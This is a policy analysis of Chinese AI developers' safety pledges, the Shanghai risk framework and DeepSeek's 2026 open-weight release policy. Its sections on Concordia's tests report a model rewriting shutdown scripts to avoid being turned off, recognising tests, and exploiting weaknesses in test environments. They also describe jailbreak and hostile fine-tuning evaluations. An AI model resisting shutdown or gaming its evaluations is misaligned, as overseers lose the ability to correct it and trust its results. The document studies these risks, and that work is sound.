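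The main Seoul promise is easier to check than anything in the AIIA commitments, because every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists twelve companies that had published one by then. Of the twenty signatories, the list includes nine of the eleven American companies, three of the six from other countries (Naver, G42 and Cohere) and none of the three from China.

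IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute are also missing from METR's list, so companies outside China broke the promise too. But China was the only country with more than one signatory where none kept it. In October 2025, AI Frontiers had similarly described compliance worldwide as "patchy" and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its pledge.

Publishing a framework doesn't necessarily fulfil the pledge either. The core of the pledge is to set capability thresholds and accept a duty to halt. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but only eight of the twenty signatories had published both. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks had neither.

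Zhipu's record is less clear than METR's list suggests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compiled a table on the Seoul commitments. The table marks Zhipu's framework as published, with "implementation in progress". But METR didn't list the framework a month later, and in July 2026 the institute itself wrote that the company "has no published framework". The table cites answers to the institute's survey for some other companies, so the Zhipu entry may also reflect what the company told the institute about a document that outsiders couldn't read. The July 2026 finding deserves more weight because it is newer and the institute made it after Zhipu had answered another survey.

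METR's list is the latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the deadline, which would excuse missing it, but by December 2025 they had been signatories for ten months.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute also grades leading AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public sources. They sent each company a survey, which Zhipu answered and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

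The table compares these grades with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

| Company | Pledges signed | Published framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Seoul and AIIA | None by June 2026 | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | AIIA | None by June 2026 | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
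| DeepSeek | AIIA | None by June 2026; policy published in December 2026 | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| MiniMax | Seoul and AIIA | None by December 2025 | – | – |
| 01.AI | Seoul and AIIA | None by December 2025 | – | – |

All three Chinese companies in the index lost points, and DeepSeek lost more than half its score. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the companies became less careful, because the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. Several competitors had also published fuller frameworks by then, which may have made the panel stricter with companies that had none. DeepSeek's F dates from six months before it published its policy, so the finding that it has no framework is out of date.

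The grades for individual areas are more informative than the averages. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. That area includes how models perform on standard safety benchmarks. All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and access for outside testers. The AIIA commitments don't require tests for severe risks.

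In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. In July 2026 the institute's panel still gave the company an F for existential safety. In its recommendations to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". It also attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative.

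Western companies also did poorly. xAI and Mistral failed overall, and the institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a red line. All four are among the eight Seoul signatories whose frameworks had both thresholds and conditions for halting deployment.

### How often companies publish test results

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the study. The firm found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

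The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of whether companies kept the AIIA commitments. The count starts in 2021, more than three years before anyone signed. It averages about 95 models per company, which suggests that it includes many minor versions. Two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the original signatories. The pledge also does not require companies to publish test results.

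The 813 models with no disclosure are more of a problem for the signatories, who promised in clause V to tell the public about potential risks. A signatory that released a model in 2025 or 2026 without any such information would have broken that promise. But a line about risks in a service agreement would satisfy the pledge, and SemiAnalysis may not have counted that as a safety disclosure.

### Safety as compliance, and the case for unpublished work

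*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026) says that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. Graylin bases this on conversations, mostly with people he doesn't name, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He heard that loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities and that they found even the existing rules burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

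Several of the people he spoke to blamed American chip controls, arguing that a developer short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They are probably partly right, since thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power, but they also want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to make the argument. The controls can't explain the missing frameworks, because a company can write and publish one without advanced chips.

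All these counts and grades measure only what companies publish. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that developers may have tested models privately. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers do safety work they haven't publicized. The institute credits Zhipu with a system for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models in internal use. It found that Alibaba has safety staff both in the Qwen team and in the company's security department. DeepSeek probably did at least some of the work on its policy while it had an F in the index. Chinese developers must also pass the CAC's tests before they offer a model to the public, but they don't have to publish the results. ChinAI cites an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan said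 that Chinese oversight of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A company used to that system might tell officials a good deal while disclosing almost nothing publicly.

Unpublished work could satisfy most of the AIIA commitments, which ask for teams, tests and secure data, but not the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Most of the examples are of the kind that Graylin's contacts described, covering security, incidents and legal requirements. None is a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, although companies might have reason to keep such tests secret.

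Western companies also respond to legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute notes that five American developers published or updated their frameworks as deadlines under EU and American laws approached. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework covering catastrophic risk. A company that does only what the law requires will therefore publish a framework in California, but in China it will produce a registration file and a set of content tests, because the CAC requires them. If Chinese developers do mostly treat safety as compliance, a regulator or a standards committee could change their behaviour faster than another pledge would.

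## The Shanghai framework that gives Chinese developers a shared template

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework), which gives Chinese developers a domestic template for setting thresholds for severe risks. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The main elements it has that the AIIA commitments lack are a level of risk at which a developer should stop (a "red line") and a procedure for working out whether a model has reached it. It also sets an earlier warning level at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards. DeepSeek drew on the framework's red lines for its December 2026 policy.

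Many procedures in version 2.0 work only if the developer controls how people use its model, and a developer loses that control when it publishes the weights. In November 2026, staff at Concordia AI and Zhipu therefore published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It goes through version 2.0 stage by stage, notes where it relies on the developer's control over use, and suggests alternatives.

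### The authors and their official standing

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds its own large models and tests those of other developers. Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, researches AI safety, runs forums and fellowships, and consults.

AI developers are among the organisations that pay Concordia AI. DeepSeek commissioned its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that they agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are sensible protections, but Concordia also used Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as a comparison model, and Zhipu was its co-author on the companion that same month. Concordia therefore helps to write the template, works with companies that might adopt it and grades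 their models. Any hope of further commissions gives it some reason to be lenient.

The framework has no official force, so no company has to follow it. But the lab has ties to the government. It was among the institutions behind CnAISDA's revised pledge, and China Daily reports that one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, praised TC260's own safety framework in a commentary on the CAC's website. Ties like these could help the lab's ideas reach regulators. But TC260 doesn't depend on the lab for a scale of risk, since its own *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has principles for grading risks.

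### How the red and yellow lines work

The Shanghai framework uses red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safety and security measures. These lines divide models into three zones. Version 2.0 sets separate red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

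| Zone | What the developer does in general | What it does with open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Deploys the model with standard measures | Publishes the weights, with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Adds safeguards and requires authorisation | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers the model only as a hosted service while it evaluates a release of the weights |
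| Red | Restricts development and deployment | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

A developer can test what a model is able to do, but can only judge how likely that ability is to lead to an outcome in the outside world, such as a successful attack on a power grid. Version 1.0 organises this judgement around three factors, abbreviated to E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is where people use the model and under what controls. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is the set of abilities the harm would require, especially any "bottleneck" ability without which it couldn't happen.

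Tse and colleagues' fourth factor is societal resilience (R), which is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. Their examples include better cyber defences and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what societal resilience can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment" over a separate test for each factor.

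The same model could therefore be above the threshold today and below it in two years, once companies have patched their software. This is more realistic than a fixed test score, because a hacking tool is less dangerous when fewer systems are vulnerable. But it also makes the threshold much harder for outsiders to check. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could decide that society is resilient enough. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Shanghai framework meets that standard only if a developer publishes its reasoning on each factor.

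Tse and colleagues want the lines set lower for open-weight models, so that a less capable model counts as dangerous. One reason is that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the altered copy, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the lines should be.

Much of the design carried over from version 1.0 to version 2.0. Both versions have red lines, yellow lines and four broad kinds of risk, and the lab's *Publications* page lists the same six stages for version 1.0 that Tse and colleagues attribute to version 2.0. The companion doesn't list what version 2.0 changed. Societal resilience, which is missing from the lab's 2025 summary of the E-T-C method, may be new in version 2.0, or Tse and colleagues may have added it themselves for open-weight models. A change to a red line would matter most to developers,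 but on this the companion only refers readers to the tables in version 2.0.

### The six stages in a cyber case

The framework's six stages are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer could apply them, for example, to a model that is very good at finding software flaws and whose weights it plans to publish.

At the identification stage, the developer works out who could use the model to cause harm, and how. The framework sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The project page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines systemic risks as those that come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing institutions, a narrower meaning than the term has in DeepSeek's policy or EU rules. In the cyber case, the obvious misuse is criminals downloading the model, removing its safeguards and attacking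 companies with it. A customer can also weaken the safeguards accidentally by training the model further on harmless data.

The companion currently covers only misuse and accidents, and reports no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control or systemic risks worse. That conclusion seems premature for loss of control. In Concordia's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails (filters and similar protections) and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. The model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is at least some evidence that open release affects the risk of loss of control.

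Next, the developer takes the red and yellow lines for cyber risk from version 2.0 and adds a wider safety margin, because it won't be able to withdraw the model.

Risk analysis starts before training. The developer estimates the "safety gap", the difference between what the model will do with its safeguards and what it could do without them. This gap tends to widen as models get larger. Before release, the developer attacks its own model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) to be as good at hacking as possible, and compares the result with open and closed models already available. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran this kind of experiment for biological and cyber misuse in 2025. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, while these attacks show more of what a determined user could get out of it.

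How much work the developer has to do also depends on how the model compares with existing ones. A release that beats the best closed models calls for the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well behind them needs only light measures. This is convenient for Chinese developers whose models trail the American leaders. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in danger without any single release raising concern. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

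At the evaluation stage, the developer assigns the model to a zone. The companion's example of a cautious release is Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Zhipu cited dual-use risks (the same abilities could serve attackers and defenders) and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access through a hosted service and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or which results cleared it for release. The staged release gave defenders a head start, but attackers had the same access once the weights were published.

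Version 2.0 fits open-weight models worst at the mitigation stage. For the yellow zone, it relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. A developer can no longer enforce these measures once it releases the weights. Tse and colleagues instead favor measures that take effect earlier, and they consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the strongest. In the studies they cite, models that never learned the material resisted later tampering much better than models patched after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

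Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good coding model, but skill at attacking software is hard to separate from skill at writing it. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to a search tool. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have a worse record. Researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

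For governance, Version 2.0 concentrates on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. After an open release, much of the practical power moves to sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope, which can check users and remove dangerous copies. Tse and colleagues leave open who is to blame when someone modifies a model and causes harm with it. If the developer later decides that a released model belonged in the red zone, it can warn people and help defenders, but it can't recall the weights.

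### What the lab's tests found

Shanghai AI Lab published a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), alongside version 1.0 to show how the analysis works on real models. The report covers seven risk areas, and none of the recent frontier models the lab tested crossed a red line. The table combines the report's results with the project page's descriptions of the tests.

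| Risk area | What the lab tests | Result in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles and autonomous attacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | AI development outside intended control | All models green |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Ability and tendency of a model to copy itself | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
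| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge; fixing problems in laboratory procedures | Most models possibly yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by several AI agents working together | No zone in the report's summary |

The biological and chemical result is the least settled. The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This leaves developers unsure whether to add the extra safeguards that the yellow zone calls for but the green zone doesn't.

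Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks as well as collusion. The lab made the cyber scenarios more complex and tested whether one model can persuade another. It also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its own memory and tools, and tried out several safeguards. In its online summary, *Safety Report — F1.5*, the lab mentions strengths in robustness and alignment and some risks that need continued monitoring, but gives no breakdown by zone.

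The 2025 results, including a green rating for cyber risk in July, are too old to be a good guide to current models. In November 2026, Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested.

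Even a current green result is weaker evidence than a yellow one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it has the capability, whereas a model that fails may have needed a better prompt, better tools or further training. It may also have behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Concordia saw frequent signs of such awareness on some standard benchmarks, including one on resistance to shutdown, and advised caution in interpreting those results. It also found that the model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can distort a score.

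Concordia's assessment also falls short of the companion's advice. Tse and colleagues write that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states, and that testing a model after hostile fine-tuning should be a necessary step before release. Concordia tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API, as an outside user would. It tried adaptive jailbreaks, but its published summary mentions no hostile fine-tuning. Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng worked on both documents, so they surely knew the assessment didn't follow the advice. The cost of such tests or the terms of the commission may explain why. Still, if the companion's own authors don't run its central test in a paid assessment, other developers are unlikely to run it without pressure.

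### What the authors borrowed and what they added

The stages mostly follow the order used in ordinary risk management. International standards already separate identifying a risk from analysing it and from evaluating whether it is acceptable. Tse and colleagues cite one of them, IEC/ISO 31010 on risk assessment techniques, including its advice to consider human and organisational factors.

Western researchers were making the same connection. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, came out five months before the Shanghai framework and has nearly the same title. Its four components are identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Shanghai framework may have borrowed from it, but two groups starting from the same standards could easily produce similar lists. In October 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by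 researchers at Oxford, SaferAI and other organisations, compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where each could strengthen the other.

The idea of stopping at a set level of danger comes from the Western frameworks that began in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these frameworks, unlike traditional risk management, have to cover abilities that don't exist yet. A yellow line helps with this by giving developers time to build safeguards before they need them.

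Concordia also belongs to the international groups where these ideas circulate. Tse, who signs its reports, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with Western specialists. He also sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities, alongside Yoshua Bengio and the Frontier Model Forum's Chris Meserole. The framework's resemblance to Western ones therefore reflects Concordia's contacts more than what Chinese developers would have written alone.

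The E-T-C method and the adaptation to open weights are the more distinctive parts. Tse and colleagues say that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They explain why those thresholds should be lower but leave the numbers to others. The lab also bases its evaluations on what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees.

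Foreign uptake is hard to judge. Bowen Zhou, a co-author of the 2025 report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), says on his Tsinghua University page that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but he doesn't name any. Zhipu had no published framework of its own in July 2026, so its part in the companion is a step forward. But the companion consists of recommendations to developers in general. It doesn't commit Zhipu to a threshold or to halting a release, so it doesn't fulfil the promise Zhipu made in Seoul.

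Tse and colleagues say that best practice and standards for open-weight releases are "urgently needed", and they cite a UN scientific panel's call for shared, standardised risk thresholds. They invite researchers, developers and policymakers to build on their text, but don't propose it to a particular standards committee. Parts of the text would convert easily into a standard, because an auditor could check whether a developer has a risk committee, has tested its model after hostile fine-tuning, and has tested again after a major change. The red lines would be harder to convert, because different auditors need to be able to apply a standard in the same way, and the companion leaves the decisive step to each developer's judgement.

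## DeepSeek's rules for releasing its strongest models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which stated for the first time when the company would keep a model's weights private. The strictest rule covers any model that matches the world's leading closed models in a dangerous area such as hacking. DeepSeek will not publish such a model's weights unless the company's own analysis shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and a red line. DeepSeek drew on the red lines in the Shanghai framework. The AIIA commitments, which DeepSeek signed in 2024, contain no such rule.

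DeepSeek posted the summary in the Transparency Center on its website, and developers soon asked whether it was about to abandon open release. By the next day the file was gone. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported the removal in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) without giving a reason, working from copies that social media users had saved. Other outlets kept describing the policy as current, so DeepSeek may only have wanted to correct something. Unless it reposts the file, people will be holding the company to a text it no longer displays.

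The document opens with a promise to keep publishing weights. DeepSeek argues that open release speeds up research, helps the economy and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. People who run a model on their own machines also keep control of their data and depend less on any single provider. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an article in the trade publication ChinaTechNews, adds that DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits for defence, since security teams can run an open model locally and build protective tools with it.

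### Four risk areas and three questions

The policy covers large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model poses a chemical or biological risk if it makes weapons of either kind easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people whose decisions have major consequences.

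DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao 赵, 2026). The definition includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power, or resisting changes to its goals.

Before a release, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas and asks, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do those things, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

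DeepSeek asks about tendency separately, recognising that capability is only part of the risk. To explain the distinction, Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, contrasts a model that is able and inclined to deceive people with one that is able but not inclined to. The risk also depends on the resources a model can use and where people deploy it.

According to Cheng (程, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the most detailed press account, DeepSeek then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It also records the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is what the model adds to dangers that already exist. Recording the cumulative contribution could help with the gradual build-up of danger that Tse and colleagues describe in their companion to the Shanghai framework, but only if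 DeepSeek counts earlier releases, including those of other companies.

DeepSeek plans to run these assessments during training and at major updates as well as before release, and it will keep monitoring how safely its models perform. If a safety score is lower than expected or changes abnormally, the company will look for the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or its detection systems.

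### Separate approval for the service and the weights

DeepSeek offers its models as a service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. Under the policy, the company assesses and approves the two kinds of release separately, so a model approved for its chatbot may not be approved for open release.

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek must test it in all four areas with the service's filters switched off, because those filters don't come with the download. The tests show roughly how the model behaves when a user first downloads it.

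The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention testing models after hostile fine-tuning, which would show what a determined user could get by training them further. Tse and colleagues consider this testing necessary before an open release. If the policy has no such tests, DeepSeek could underestimate the danger of models whose weights it can't recall.

Cheng's account groups DeepSeek's safeguards into three layers:

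- Safety training within the model. DeepSeek checks where its training data comes from, cleans and filters the text, and then trains the model further on labelled examples.
- Guardrails on the hosted service, which work alongside the safety training.
- Measures for open weights. DeepSeek publishes a model card (a document describing the model) and sometimes a technical report, and its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the harms in the policy. After release it follows news reports and research about the model and takes reports of problems.

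Only the training changes the model that people download. Cheng says in general terms that DeepSeek strictly cleans and filters its training data, but does not say whether it removes dangerous material such as methods for enhancing viruses. The legal terms offer even less protection, because the MIT licence permits use for any purpose. Any ban on misuse would have to come from separate terms, which a criminal would ignore.

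The policy also covers the theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them. This protection would matter much more for a model that DeepSeek had decided was too dangerous to publish than for one whose weights it was about to release.

### What each tier requires

DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, L1, L2 or L3, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models currently available and with the world's leading models that companies offer only through controlled access, such as an API.

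The company makes this comparison separately in each risk area, regardless of the model's overall ranking. For example, a model could be less capable than other models overall and still be the best at helping with chemical weapons.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments, including tests without the service's filters |
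| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis; apply safeguards strictly, preferring those that still work after release; complete the tests without filters and consider a staged release; obtain the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin below the red line; record the margin internally; obtain the ethics committee's approval |

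L2 adds procedures, and L3 also requires a documented safety margin from the red lines, without which DeepSeek may not release the model. At L2, DeepSeek has to analyse the model against the red lines, but none of the three conditions Cheng lists requires the analysis to find a safety margin. DeepSeek's general rule against any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable still applies, so the committee would have to judge whether to release an L2 model that came close to a red line.

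The accounts don't repeat the L2 safeguards under L3. DeepSeek presumably means those safeguards to apply at L3 too, since otherwise it would require stricter safeguards for a less capable model.

A model's highest tier in any area sets the release conditions for the whole model. A model at L1 in three areas and L3 in the fourth has to meet the L3 conditions before anyone can download it, because DeepSeek can't publish the model's ability to write essays while withholding its ability to find software flaws. The company could try to remove the dangerous ability and test the altered model again.

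The special bar at L3 applies only to releasing weights. DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its website and API if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Users outside China might therefore have access to the strongest DeepSeek models only as a service on the company's own servers. ChinaTechNews points out that people who want to run a model themselves would then have to use an older or less risky one.

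The tiers work properly only while closed models are ahead of open ones. The success of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in coding suggests that closed models may not stay ahead. If an open-weight model also took the lead in one of the four risk areas, no model could be at L2 there. A new model between the best closed model and the best open one would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. DeepSeek could resolve this overlap by always applying the stricter tier, but the accounts include no such rule.

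### The red-line analysis and the people who approve it

DeepSeek draws on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for its red-line analysis. There are five red lines for the four risk areas because the framework separates biological from chemical risks. DeepSeek also uses the framework's three factors: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

For an open-weight model that is good at hacking, the company would have to assume that criminals can run it without filters. It would then judge whether the model gives them enough help to carry out the kind of attack the red line describes.

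*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. The company also doesn't promise to publish the full safety margin analysis for its strongest models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the L3 requirement as documented evidence of a "sufficient" margin, and DeepSeek's experts decide what is sufficient. Cheng lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

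If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. Its options then include pausing the release, using a different version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). These options all concern release, whereas signatories of the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek never signed, also promise to stop developing a model in the extreme case. A company that halts only the release can still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

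DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. DeepSeek also needs the committee's approval to release the weights of any model at L2 or L3. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but the press accounts don't mention a permanent seat for them.

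The company also separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for someone with a launch date to meet to pressure the testers. But this separation doesn't extend to the committee, which includes people from product, operations, safety and legal. Including product and operations staff makes sense because they know how customers use the models, but they are also likely to be the most directly affected by a delay. It is unclear from the accounts whether the safety members can block a release or whether a simple majority decides.

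### What outsiders will be able to check

DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card will give the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses and known limitations, and describe the training data and how the company handled personal information in it. It will also include a statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. That statement must list the risk areas covered, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and explain the decision to release.

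This improves on the AIIA commitments because anyone can see that DeepSeek has broken its promise if its next model arrives without such a statement. Chinese developers have released most of their models without any safety disclosure, so even a short summary of results with every release would set DeepSeek apart.

Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the decision was right. Cheng doesn't list the model's tier among the card's contents, and DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internal. The result could also change considerably depending on which models DeepSeek uses for comparison and which tests it relies on to decide that its own model is weaker. A developer that wanted to avoid L2 could choose a test on which its model did badly.

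Liu, writing for the financial outlet Yicai, doubts whether companies will strictly enforce rules of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek hasn't yet faced that conflict under its policy. It would if it built a model good enough to take the lead from Moonshot or OpenAI, because that model would be both the most valuable to release and the most likely to reach L2 or L3.

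### Concordia's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek had paid for but could not revise. The policy draws on a framework that Concordia co-wrote, which has made Concordia slightly less independent of DeepSeek.

Concordia tested V4 Pro for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424, and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are open-weight, so the comparison covers both groups that DeepSeek uses for its tiers.

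The tests combined standard benchmarks with attacks on the model, both with and without guardrails. Concordia also checked whether benchmark questions might have leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores. It then searched the test logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a task it could do, or found an unintended shortcut.

V4 Pro trailed the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, but Concordia was still concerned about misuse, mainly in cyberattacks and biology. The model outperformed human baselines on some biology tests, and it may reduce the knowledge needed for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was substantial, but it was weaker than the strongest models tested in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

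The new version's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was also much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models.

On loss of control, Concordia found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. Its behaviour was more worrying, because it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

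The model often recognised the shutdown test, so those percentages may be wrong. They would be too low if the model behaved better because it detected the test, but could be too high if it treated the scenario as a game with nothing at stake.

Deliberate attacks considerably weakened V4 Pro's safety training. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area, when Concordia used adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker adjusts in response to the model's behaviour. Guardrails improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

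Concordia supports its claim to expertise partly by noting that the European AI Office selected it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The invitation did not accredit Concordia, though the Office considered experience in testing models when it chose the participants.

### V4 Pro under the new tiers

Concordia's results for V4 Pro 0813 make it possible to apply DeepSeek's tiers to a real model. This is only an illustration, because the model is older than the policy and Concordia did not assign it to a tier.

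V4 Pro was weaker than the best open-weight model in every area, so it would be at L1 in all four of the policy's areas (the policy counts chemical and biological risks as one area). Adding stronger reference models wouldn't change that. Once the model had passed the ordinary safety assessments, DeepSeek could offer it as a service and publish its weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

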